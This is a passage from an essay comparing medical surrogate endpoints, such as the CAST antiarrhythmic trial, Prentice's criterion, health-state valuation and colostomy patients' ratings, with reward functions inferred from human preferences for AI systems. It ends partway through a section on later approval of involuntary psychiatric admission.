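# Where the surrogate endpoint analogy breaks down for inferred human values

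## How medicine checks a surrogate endpoint, and what inferred rewards lack

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Blood pressure is used in place of strokes, tumour shrinkage in place of survival, and bone density in place of fractures. The outcome being replaced is called the final endpoint, or the true, clinical or target endpoint. It is usually an event that patients notice and want to avoid, such as death or loss of sight. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20 and 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease area and the definition of a surrogate.

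Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also work from stand-ins. A system meant to act for people's good needs an estimate of what is good for them, and developers usually infer it from people's choices, their ratings or the answers they approve of. The result, called an inferred reward, is a numerical function intended to score how good outcomes are for people. An inferred reward resembles a surrogate endpoint, which medicine tests by comparing it with the final endpoint, the outcome it replaces. Every step of that test uses the final endpoint, and it is unclear what observation could serve as one for human values.

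### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack (myocardial infarction) often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which a lower chamber of the heart contracts before it has had time to fill. Leefmann (2021) explains in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which chaotic electrical activity stops the heart from pumping, and that large population studies had tied between 25 and 50 per cent of sudden cardiac deaths to disturbed rhythms. According to Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), ventricular arrhythmia was associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. These findings made the extra beats look like a good target, since a drug that removed them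 ought to save lives.

Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, removed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, although nobody had run a trial to see whether fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. Some experts had objected to the choice of endpoint. Leefmann relies on a history by Bennett Holman, in which the FDA and the drug companies held a conference on whether approval trials should count deaths or extra beats, and the company-supported chairman steered the discussion away from critics. Leefmann assumes that history is correct and does not test it, so the charge of bias depends on Holman's accuracy, but the evidence on deaths was missing whether or not the conference was biased.

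The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, filled this gap. The investigators enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had six or more extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms. In a first phase, they gave each patient the study drugs and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats went away. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who entered this phase (75 per cent) responded to one of the drugs. The investigators randomised only these responders, to the drug or to a placebo. This matters because every patient in the drug groups had already responded on the surrogate, so if suppressing extra beats protected people, the protection should have appeared in these patients.

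The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final analysis covered 1,498 patients, of whom 432 took encainide, 425 took its placebo, 323 took flecainide, and 318 took its placebo. The deaths for the two drugs combined, and for their placebos combined, were as follows.

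| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo, a difference that Journal Watch (1991) called highly significant. Doctors prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but the drugs multiplied those deaths. Most of the excess in other cardiac deaths was among patients who had a second heart attack and went into shock (11 on the drugs, 3 on placebo). The investigators could not explain how the drugs had killed patients.

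The drug and placebo groups differed in deaths but had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and angina, and even of the nonlethal rhythm disturbances that such drugs can provoke. A researcher who distrusted extra beats and checked all of these other outcomes too would still have found no warning.

The count is also limited, because a final endpoint settles the matter only for the treatments and patients in which someone has observed it. The 1989 report left open whether the result applied to other kinds of patient, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent clinical review, argues that cardiologists later stretched it to heart conditions that the trial had not included.

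### Prentice's condition, and why it is too strict

Medicine needed a rule for deciding in advance which surrogates to trust. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the first formal one. He reserved the word "surrogate" for a measurement with a demanding property: a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the final endpoint. To make this usable he turned it into a condition on death rates (or on the rate of any other final event):

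λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

Here λ is the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive, S(t) is the record of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. The equation means that once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate record, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the death rate. All of the treatment's effect on death passes through the surrogate. A second condition is that the surrogate record must carry some information about the death rate.

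Extra beats meet the second condition but not the first. If treatment had affected death only through extra beats, and fewer extra beats had meant less risk, patients on encainide and flecainide would have died less often than patients on placebo. Fleming and DeMets write, "A correlate does not a surrogate make," and describe four ways a correlate can fail. First, it may not lie on the causal path from disease to death. Second, the disease may cause death through several paths, and the treatment may block only the one that runs through the surrogate. Third, the treatment may work through paths that bypass the surrogate, so the surrogate does not reflect its effect. Fourth, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease, a possibility they consider the most important.

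Under Prentice's definition, a measurement is a surrogate only for a given outcome under given treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it would be a poor choice for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a record of cigarettes smoked might stand in for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill that protects smokers' lungs.

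Almost no real measurement can meet the condition. In Prentice's own example, researchers studying breast cancer screening use a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as the surrogate for death from the disease. Their definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis run almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, since otherwise screening could save lives among them that the surrogate would not show. It must also be narrow enough that women with the diagnosis run the same risk whether or not they attended screening.

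Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, add statistical objections. To confirm the condition, a researcher must adjust for the surrogate and then find no significant remaining effect of treatment. A failure to find an effect does not prove that there is none, and a small trial will fail to find one quite easily. The condition can also reject a surrogate that predicts perfectly. Their argument is general, but a small case shows it. Let a treatment add one unit to both the surrogate S and the outcome T, and let patients differ by some amount e that shows up once in S and twice in T. With Z equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest:

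S = Z + e, T = Z + 2e, and therefore T = 2S − Z

T can be calculated exactly from S and Z, and the treatment's effect on S equals its effect on T. But Z remains in the last equation, so Prentice's condition fails.

### The comparison across trials

A regulator with a surrogate result for a new drug wants to know how large an effect on deaths to expect. A single trial supplies only one effect on the surrogate and one effect on deaths. Their ratio predicts the next drug's performance only if it stays constant from trial to trial, which one trial cannot show. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) therefore uses a collection of trials. For each trial, the researcher estimates the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the final endpoint, then plots one against the other across trials and measures how well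 the first predicts the second, which is called the trial-level association.

An association among individual patients is different from an association among treatments. People with lower blood pressure may live longer, but this does not establish that treatments that lower blood pressure further prevent more deaths. When CAST began, there was strong evidence for the patient-level association and none for the treatment-level one. Agencies that decide which drugs a health system pays for recognize this difference. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote guidance for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that patient-level association alone is not enough, especially when it comes from a single trial.

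Five invented trials show the calculation. Each compares a different blood-pressure drug with a placebo.

| Trial | Fall in blood pressure (mm Hg) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 |

Write x for the fall in blood pressure and y for the deaths prevented. Their averages are 6 and 8. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is

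slope = Σ(x − 6)(y − 8) / Σ(x − 6)² = 56 / 40 = 1.4

so each further mm Hg goes with 1.4 more deaths prevented per 1,000 patients. R-squared, the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, is 56² / (40 × 82), or about 0.96, where 82 is the sum of the squared distances of y from its average. That is a very good surrogate. A sixth drug that lowered blood pressure by 7 mm Hg should prevent about 9.4 deaths per 1,000.

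Researchers can test such a line before they rely on it. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, work with multiple sclerosis trials, where relapses and brain lesions on a scan are candidate surrogates for worsening disability. They hide one trial's disability result, predict it from that trial's surrogate results and all the other trials, and check whether the hidden result falls inside the predicted range. They repeat this for every trial. In the invented data, if we hide the 14 in trial 5, the line fitted to the other four trials has a slope of 1.3 and predicts 13.

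The surrogate threshold effect gives a practical summary. Weir and Taylor describe it as the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify concluding that the final endpoint would improve too. For these five trials it is about 3.2 mm Hg, based on a 95 per cent prediction interval that ignores the sampling error within each trial. There is less agreement on how high R-squared must be. Germany's assessment institute uses fixed cut-offs, while Weir and Taylor think the context should count as well.

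If we delete the right-hand column, we still have the averages and squared distances for blood pressure, so the bottom of the fraction is still 40. But the top needs a value of y for each trial, and we no longer have any, so we can't calculate the slope or R-squared. Adding a thousand trials, measuring blood pressure every minute, and eliminating measurement error wouldn't help, because none of these would give us a value of y.

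Without the deaths column, we can't tell even whether the slope is positive or negative. If the empty column held 3, 4, 9, 10 and 14 deaths prevented, the slope would be 1.4. If those were deaths caused, the slope would be −1.4, with the same R-squared of 0.96. The blood-pressure column would be identical in both cases, so it can't show whether this family of drugs saves lives or kills. The method of Bujkiewicz and colleagues can't fill the gap, because it hides one figure at a time and depends on having the others. A pharmacologist might borrow a slope from an older class of drugs, but that slope was itself estimated from recorded deaths. The remaining option is to argue from mechanism and from correlations among patients, which is how the case for suppressing extra heartbeats was made.

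Statisticians call the outcome in CAST the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better final outcomes, yet makes the final outcome worse. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*. Some trait of the patient raises both the surrogate and the outcome by α, while the treatment raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1. With their other assumptions, the correlation between surrogate and outcome is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5). At α = 10 it is 0.94, and the treatment still harms everyone who receives it. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for assessing the danger, all of which take judgement to answer. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists them: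 whether the treatment might do harm other than through the surrogate, whether some third factor might explain the correlation, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others.

### How an AI system comes to have an inferred reward

Reinforcement learning is a common way of training AI systems. A programmer supplies a reward, which is a rule for scoring results, and the system learns by trial and error to score well. This works when somebody can write the rule down, as in chess, but a rule for scoring helpful answers or considerate driving is much harder to write. Two families of methods estimate the reward from people instead.

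Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that would explain observed behaviour. For example, a driver might regularly choose a longer road that avoids a school. The algorithm considers candidate rewards, such as one that counts only travel time and another that also penalises passing schools. It predicts which road a driver with each reward would tend to take, and gives more weight to the rewards whose predictions match the driver's choices. It also has to assume something about how competently people pursue what they value, since behaviour alone does not determine the reward.

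A reward model starts from judgements. Developers show people two outputs from a system, such as two answers to the same question, and ask which is better. They then fit a function r that gives every output a score, in such a way that the scores reproduce the judgements as well as possible. A standard choice is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives 50 per cent if the two scores are equal, 73 per cent if A scores one point higher, and 88 per cent if A scores two points higher. Once the function fits well, developers use it in place of the human judges and train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

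With both methods in view, one can set the parts of a drug trial beside the parts of an AI system's situation.

| Part of a trial | In CAST | For an inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Encainide or flecainide | What the AI system does: an answer, a recommendation, an action |
| Comparison | Placebo | A different answer or action, or no system at all |
| Surrogate endpoint | Extra beats on a heart monitor | Choices, ratings, approval |
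| Final endpoint | Death | ? |

The inferred reward summarises the third row by condensing many choices or ratings into one function, which it extends to outputs that nobody has rated. The function may wrongly predict what people would choose or how they would rate, and developers can find this error by comparing its predictions with fresh ratings. Or it may predict ratings well while the ratings are a bad guide to what is good for people. Fresh ratings cannot reveal this second error, for the same reason that more blood-pressure readings cannot supply a slope. A report that a reward model predicts 90 per cent of new human comparisons would therefore belong in the surrogate column.

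Some machine-learning systems can fill in the fourth row. In online advertising, Xu and colleagues explain, advertisers want purchases, but publishers choose which advertisements to show based on clicks or visits because purchases come later. Once the purchases have happened, one can calculate how many are lost by using a click-based rule instead of a purchase-based one. Xu and colleagues call this loss surrogate regret. Their method can use clicks from one group of people and purchases from another, but it still needs purchase data because the loss is measured in purchases.

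They also show that a surrogate has to meet higher demands when someone uses it to choose. Suppose an action helps everybody, the surrogate correctly shows this, and there are resources to reach only half the population. The surrogate may still rank people in the wrong order, so that the help goes to the half who benefit least, which is worse than choosing at random. A system that trains against an inferred reward constantly chooses among outputs, so the reward must be right about the order and size of effects as well as their direction.

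### What the final endpoint has to be like

Death did its work in CAST because it had four properties that are easy to overlook when they are all present.

1. It can be observed in usable time.
2. The treatment does not change the standard by which anyone judges the outcome.
3. People accept it as what matters.
4. It can be observed for many treatments.

The list is a device for comparing cases and has no standing in the surrogate literature, though each item reflects something in that literature.

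The first property took ten months in CAST, soon enough to stop the use of the drugs in such patients. This is not always so easy. Fleming and DeMets estimate that a trial of the drug finasteride against prostate cancer might need more than 50,000 men if it counted deaths or symptoms, so its designers used biopsy results at seven years instead.

The same trial shows how the second property can fail. Finasteride changes the level of the blood marker that prompts doctors to take a biopsy. It also shrinks the prostate and alters its texture, which can change how often a biopsy gives a false positive. The treatment thus interferes with the measurement used to judge it. Encainide could not distort a count of deaths in this way, because the criterion for death is the same whether a patient takes the drug or a placebo. Patients' own reports of their health are easier to distort, since illness and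 treatment can change how people rate the same condition. An AI system that informs, advises or persuades people acts directly on the judgement they later use to rate it, so it is doubtful from the start that inferred rewards have the second property.

Acceptance, the third property, was unusually easy in CAST because the patients had few symptoms, so there was little relief to weigh against the deaths. It is harder in heart failure. The drug milrinone raised patients' capacity for exercise, but a larger trial later found that 29 per cent of those taking it died, against 23 per cent on placebo. Fleming and DeMets grant that being able to exercise has value in itself, and conclude that patients and doctors need to know both effects before they decide. People who weigh these effects differently can still agree on what they are weighing, because both have been measured. With an inferred reward,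 people may disagree about whether to measure what people approve of, how they feel, or what they would want if they knew more.

The fourth property makes the regression possible. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several classes of drug. On average, the treatments cut cholesterol by 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent and overall mortality rose by 1 per cent. A later trial of simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent. Researchers could see that these ways of lowering cholesterol differed in their effect on mortality because they had counted deaths in the same way for all of them. They could not fit a regression to an outcome that they could observe only once, for one intervention.

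### Surrogates that nobody validated

One could object that this holds AI to a standard that medicine does not meet, and there is good evidence for that objection. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogate markers that it has accepted, or would accept, as grounds for approving a drug. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the table does not show how strong the evidence is for any of them. The memo cites a recent evaluation which found that most surrogates used to approve drugs for chronic diseases other than cancer lacked high-strength evidence of an association with clinical outcomes. In cancer, a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA found only one with a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. The memo argues for reform and reports these findings second-hand, but they are consistent with each other,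 and the history of CAST makes them plausible.

In at least two cases, the FDA approved a drug based on a surrogate after its advisory committee and its own scientific staff had recommended against approval. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a wasting disease, because a small trial had found a small rise in the protein dystrophin. The FDA approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and when the Federation of American Scientists wrote its memo, no completed study had confirmed a clinical benefit. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains.

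So medicine often does not check a surrogate against patients' clinical condition, but it can. The FDA's statistical reviewers compared changes in amyloid with changes in patients' clinical condition in the main aducanumab trials and found no association. They could do this because the trials had recorded both. The rules for accelerated approval, the route by which both drugs reached the market, also depend on being able to check. A manufacturer may start with an unvalidated surrogate, but it must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit and can lose the approval if it does not.

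Checking a surrogate endpoint against the outcome it stands for is harder for some diseases than for others. A rare disease may have too few patients for a trial that counts deaths, and a trial of a slow disease may run out of funding before it has an answer. A regulator with more patients, money and time would know what to measure. But a developer with unlimited funds and raters would still have to decide which observation, if any, shows that an inferred reward correctly captures what is good for people.

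## Colostomy patients and the value of a health state

Drug regulators face a smaller version of this decision, because they must define what counts as a benefit to a patient. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* defines a clinical benefit as a positive effect on how a person "feels, functions, or survives". Survival is the easiest of the three to establish, since a count of deaths does not depend on how anyone rates a patient's condition. Feeling is the hardest, because researchers can learn about pain or tiredness only if somebody reports it. The FDA accepts reports from patients, clinicians and other observers, such as a parent.

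Functioning lies in between. The FDA also recognises performance tests, such as a timed walk, which depend more on measurement than on opinion. But someone still has to judge how many seconds of improvement would matter to a patient, and how many would make up for nausea caused by the drug. Medicine's final endpoints therefore include valuations as well as counts, and researchers have spent decades trying to measure those valuations.

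### The time trade-off

The time trade-off is one way to put a number on a state of health. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living ten years with a condition and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If the person would accept eight healthy years in place of ten with the condition, then

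value of the condition = 8 / 10 = 0.8

Full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. Multiplying a health state's value by the years lived in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so ten years at 0.8 count as eight QALYs. Agencies use QALYs to compare treatments for different diseases. The standard gamble, another way to value a health state, measures the risk of death a person would accept for a cure.

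An agency has to choose whose answers about the value of a health state to use. Kahneman (2008) said in a lecture on health economics that Britain, like most places, uses the public's. Patients often answer differently. Riis, Loewenstein and Baron cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. The size of the gap depends on the condition. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients gave severe bowel disease an average time trade-off value of 0.73, against 0.65 from the public, but the two groups valued mild disease almost identically (0.87 and 0.88). In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that the gap reverses for pain, with people in pain giving it a lower value than other people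 did. The researchers had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign.

Kahneman thought that sighted people who say how many years of life they would give up to avoid blindness are expressing fear, since they are not blind when they answer. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Most people say they would rather have a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel, than die. But *Colostomy Is Better Than Death* (Witteman, Ubel and colleagues, 2010) found that some people choose a treatment with a 4 per cent risk of death over an otherwise identical one with a 4 per cent risk of a colostomy.

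### Current and former patients

In a colostomy, a surgeon makes an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse the operation, so some people have lived with a colostomy and now live without one. If the public undervalues life with a colostomy only because most people don't know what it is like, these former patients should value it about as highly as current patients do.

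Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients by mail, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public online. All three groups valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did, and a value similar to the public's. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, report from this research that the median current patient, if they had 120 months left to live, would give up 18 of them for normal bowel function. That puts the value of life with a colostomy at 102/120, or 0.85.

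Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients misremembered their time with a colostomy and relied on a theory of what a colostomy must do to a person's life. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), a later study by some of the same researchers, makes this less certain. It followed patients at the University of Michigan who had just had a colostomy or an ileostomy, a similar opening from the small intestine. Thirty had a permanent opening and 41 had one that surgeons might later reverse. In surveys one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital, the patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

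| Average score | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The patients with the worse prognosis ended up more satisfied. On both measures, the difference between the two trends and the rise among permanent patients were statistically significant, but the fall among reversible patients could have been due to chance. Symptoms do not explain the result, because both groups reported similar symptoms and were increasingly bothered by them over time. Smith and colleagues think the hope of a reversal may have stopped people from coming to terms with their condition.

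The study was small, and some patients died or withdrew. In the reversible group, 13 patients had their colostomies reversed within six months, so those still answering were still waiting for reversal and may have had particular reason to be discouraged. Only 19 permanent and 14 reversible patients supplied scores at both the start and the end, though the pattern held among these 33. Researchers could not assign permanent colostomies at random, and cancer was more common in the permanent group. The team adjusted for cancer and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

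Even so, the result suggests another interpretation of the 2006 comparison. The former patients' colostomies had all turned out to be reversible. If such patients adapt less well, they may have remembered correctly that life with a colostomy was bad for them. *It must be awful for them* also suggests that people may judge a state of health by its distance from their current one, which is life with the bag for current patients and life without it for former patients. In that case, neither group is mistaken. On any of these explanations, people who have lived with a colostomy still disagree about its value, so asking only them would not produce a single answer.

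### Response shift and the then-test

The same difficulty arises when a trial compares a patient's ratings of her own health before and after treatment. Suppose a woman rates her health at 60 out of 100 before an operation and at 60 again a year later. The operation may have done nothing, or her health may have improved while her standard for a rating of 60 rose.

In their influential 1999 paper, *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz describe a response shift as a change in what a person's rating of their own life means. Patients may recalibrate the scale, rating pain they once called severe as moderate after they have known worse. They may also change their priorities, such as caring more about family and less about work, or change their idea of what quality of life is.

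The then-test is meant to correct for recalibration. At the second survey, the researcher also asks the patient to rate her earlier health again by the standard she uses now. If she answers 45, the calculation is

apparent change = 60 − 60 = 0

corrected change = 60 − 45 = 15

The researcher concludes that the operation improved her health by 15 points, and that a stricter standard had hidden the gain. This conclusion holds only if she remembers her earlier health correctly. If her standard never changed but she now remembers the months before surgery as worse than they were, she will also answer 45, and the researcher will wrongly credit the operation with a 15-point gain.

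People sometimes misremember their health. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled their health at the start of the study as worse, on seven of ten scales, than they had rated it at the time. Their average score for role functioning, which covers work and everyday activities, was 72 at the time and 41 in recollection. The article treats this difference as an error of memory. A researcher looking for response shift could instead treat the 41 as the corrected starting point, and the two scores alone would not show which interpretation was right.

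Some other patients remember their earlier health better. *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found that people who had hip or knee replacements recalled their earlier health as only slightly worse than they had reported at the time, and the differences were not statistically significant. Results for hernia surgery are mixed. In *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, hernia patients' recalled scores matched their original ones fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.73, but at the later follow-up they overstated an average improvement of 20.6 points by a further 10.5. Gall bladder patients overstated their improvement by more, and their recalled scores were more closely related to how they felt when asked. The then-test may therefore be reasonable for hip replacement patients and misleading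 for cancer patients. To find out, a researcher needs to know how well patients remember, but comparing their recalled ratings with those they made before treatment can't establish that if the standard they rate by may have changed since.

### Whether adaptation is a gain

Adapted patients might be reporting contentment they do not feel. They may want to appear to be coping, or they may have lowered their standard for a good day. In that case, the permanent colostomy patients would have been no better off at six months than at one week, whatever they reported on the survey.

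Loewenstein and Ubel describe several attempts to detect such an error. In one, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from their clinic, and the other half that a university was surveying people in the area. The second group did not know that the callers knew about their illness, yet the two groups reported the same satisfaction. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people spent a week carrying handheld computers that prompted them at random moments to record their mood, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly.

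A third study tested whether patients had changed how they used the scale. People with diabetes or emphysema rated their own condition and 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. If the patients had simply become more generous raters, they would have scored the whole list higher than healthy people did. The patients scored their own disease higher, but used the scale the same way as healthy people for the rest. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that adaptation is mostly real, although they found recalibration elsewhere, since older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do.

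Adaptation also has limits. A review quoted by Econlib describes two large national surveys that followed people for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and found moderate to large losses of wellbeing. Interviews with colostomy patients had mixed results. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a review of such interviews, describes people who adapted gradually and spoke of a second chance. The patients in *Self-management experience in adults with colostomies due to colorectal cancer* found the condition endurable but did not get used to it.

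Patients who feel well still want to be rid of their condition. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that colostomy patients reported moods similar to other people's but would give up 15 per cent of their remaining lives for normal bowel function. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of theirs to be free of their condition. Fear of the unknown does not explain these answers, since the patients knew the condition first-hand, though they might have overestimated how much better life would be without it. Their answers are a problem for measuring a condition by patients' own feelings rather than healthy people's fears, as Kahneman's argument for basing public policy on experience would have us do.

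Another experiment makes it less likely that a simple forecasting error is the whole explanation. Loewenstein, Ubel and others asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider how their feelings about them had faded. Afterwards, people expected a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But when the same exercise came before a time trade-off or a standard gamble, it did not significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability.

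Loewenstein and Ubel take this as evidence that people care about things that mood ratings do not capture, such as the range of activities open to them and the meaning they find in their lives. They warn that if we judged by mood alone, a rise in the number of people with paraplegia might not count as a loss. On their account, patients who adapt really do feel better, but they still cannot do everything they could before. Further checks on whether the ratings are honest would not settle how much weight to give to how patients feel and to what they can do, because that disagreement is about what health is for. Loewenstein and Ubel recommend combining both kinds of measure in a way that depends on the case.

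### Trading survival for speech

People want more than survival, so we can't avoid these problems by counting only deaths. Barbara McNeil, Ralph Weichselbaum and Stephen Pauker studied this in *Speech and Survival* (1981), using cancer of the larynx, or voice box. Removing the larynx gave patients a better chance of survival than radiation did, but they lost their normal speech, which radiation preserved. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 executives) and calculated from their answers that about one in five would choose radiation.

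None of the volunteers had cancer, so Kahneman's objection about fear applies to them. It has less force against the colostomy patients, who knew the condition first-hand when they made a similar trade. People will even give up healthy life for a better death. In a study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, participants considered two patients who each spent their last 30 days in intensive care, one of whom had less pain, more control over their surroundings, more say in treatment and more support for their family. Three-quarters of participants would shorten the patient's healthy life for at least one of these improvements, and the median trade for all four was 8.3 months of healthy life, although the improvements lasted only one month.

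### How far a valuation can change the verdict

These disagreements can determine which treatment a patient should have. Boyd and colleagues (1990) collected values for life with a colostomy from five groups, including rectal cancer patients who had been through surgery or radiotherapy, specialist doctors and healthy people, and found that the comparison between treatments depended on whose values they used. To see why, suppose patients live an average of ten years with a colostomy after surgery, or eight years in full health after radiotherapy.

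| Value of life with a colostomy | Surgery (QALYs) | Radiotherapy (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 8 |

Surgery is better if life with a colostomy is valued at 0.85, the current patients' median, but radiotherapy is better if it is valued at 0.70, as somebody without a colostomy might well value it. The same patients die at the same times in every row.

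Researchers make such choices even when they never mention QALYs. Many heart trials use a composite endpoint, which combines several kinds of event into one count. According to *From Survival to Significance*, the Duke Clinical Research Institute's report on a 2025 meeting held there, the usual composites treat a death, a stroke and a heart attack as equal. This equal weighting is a valuation that many patients would probably reject. The report recommends work on newer methods that rank outcomes with input from the people concerned. These methods would make the valuation more open but would not remove it.

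So medicine settles part of its final endpoint by agreement. Patients disagree about what is good for them and their standards change, just as with people in general, so neither fact alone disqualifies an inferred reward. In this respect, health and human values differ in degree.

Deaths still limit what a valuation can justify. Suppose longer follow-up shows that patients live seven years after surgery instead of ten. Living with a colostomy cannot be worth more than full health, so its value is at most 1, and surgery is worth at most seven QALYs. Radiotherapy would then be better whether current patients, former patients or the public supplied the value. The deaths in CAST were decisive in much the same way.

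Developers could use the same kind of limit where an AI system's advice affects whether people live or die. But most of what an inferred reward scores, such as the quality of an answer or the wisdom of a recommendation, can't be checked against survival figures. If current and former users of a system disagreed about its value as sharply as current and former colostomy patients disagree about life with a colostomy, developers would have only the two sets of valuations and no survival figures to rule either out.

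## Later approval of involuntary psychiatric admission

A patient in a severe episode of mental illness may refuse to enter hospital, then say a month later that she needed to be there. Every US state and many other countries allow doctors to admit such a patient against her will, usually because she is a danger to herself or others or cannot look after herself. These laws rest on the assumption that acute illness stops people from recognising their need for care. If so, they should recognise it once they recover. Researchers have asked thousands of patients whether they needed admission, so these cases are a good test of later endorsement as a final check.

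### The "thank you" theory

Under what the psychiatrist Alan Stone called the "thank you" theory, doctors may admit a patient against her will if she will be grateful once she has recovered. On this view, her refusal deserves less weight than usual because her illness produced it, and her later gratitude is the evidence that it did.

The patient's gratitude comes after the decision to admit, so a doctor has to predict it. The patient must also have recovered by then, and somebody has to judge whether they have. If a doctor took gratitude as a sign of recovery, the theory would be true by definition, because any patient who still objected would count as still ill.

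The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that if a reasonable number of patients later approve of their admission, doctors may have been right not to place too much weight on patients' refusals. But later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal, and the argument leaves open what number is reasonable.

### Needing hospital and being grateful for it

Researchers who first tested the theory had trouble choosing which patients to ask. One study followed up only patients who had objected strongly at first. Extreme opinions tend to soften over time anyway, so some movement towards approval was likely even if treatment had changed nobody's mind.

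*Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999) used a better design. The researchers interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them involuntary, within two days of admission to a hospital in Pennsylvania or Virginia. They interviewed 62 per cent of the patients again some weeks after discharge, when the patients were no longer under any legal compulsion.

Of 64 patients who said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52 per cent) later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had originally seen a need for hospital changed their minds. If people had been answering carelessly, similar numbers should have moved each way.

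Patients might also have given kinder answers about everything because they were in a better mood. The researchers could test this because they had asked about other aspects of the admission both times. Patients' beliefs about needing hospital had changed, but their ratings of how much others had coerced them, how fairly staff had treated them and how they felt about the admission did not improve. The researchers also found little sign of gratitude. They compare the admission with other ordeals at the hands of someone disrespectful, after which a person may think she is better off for the experience without wanting to thank anyone.

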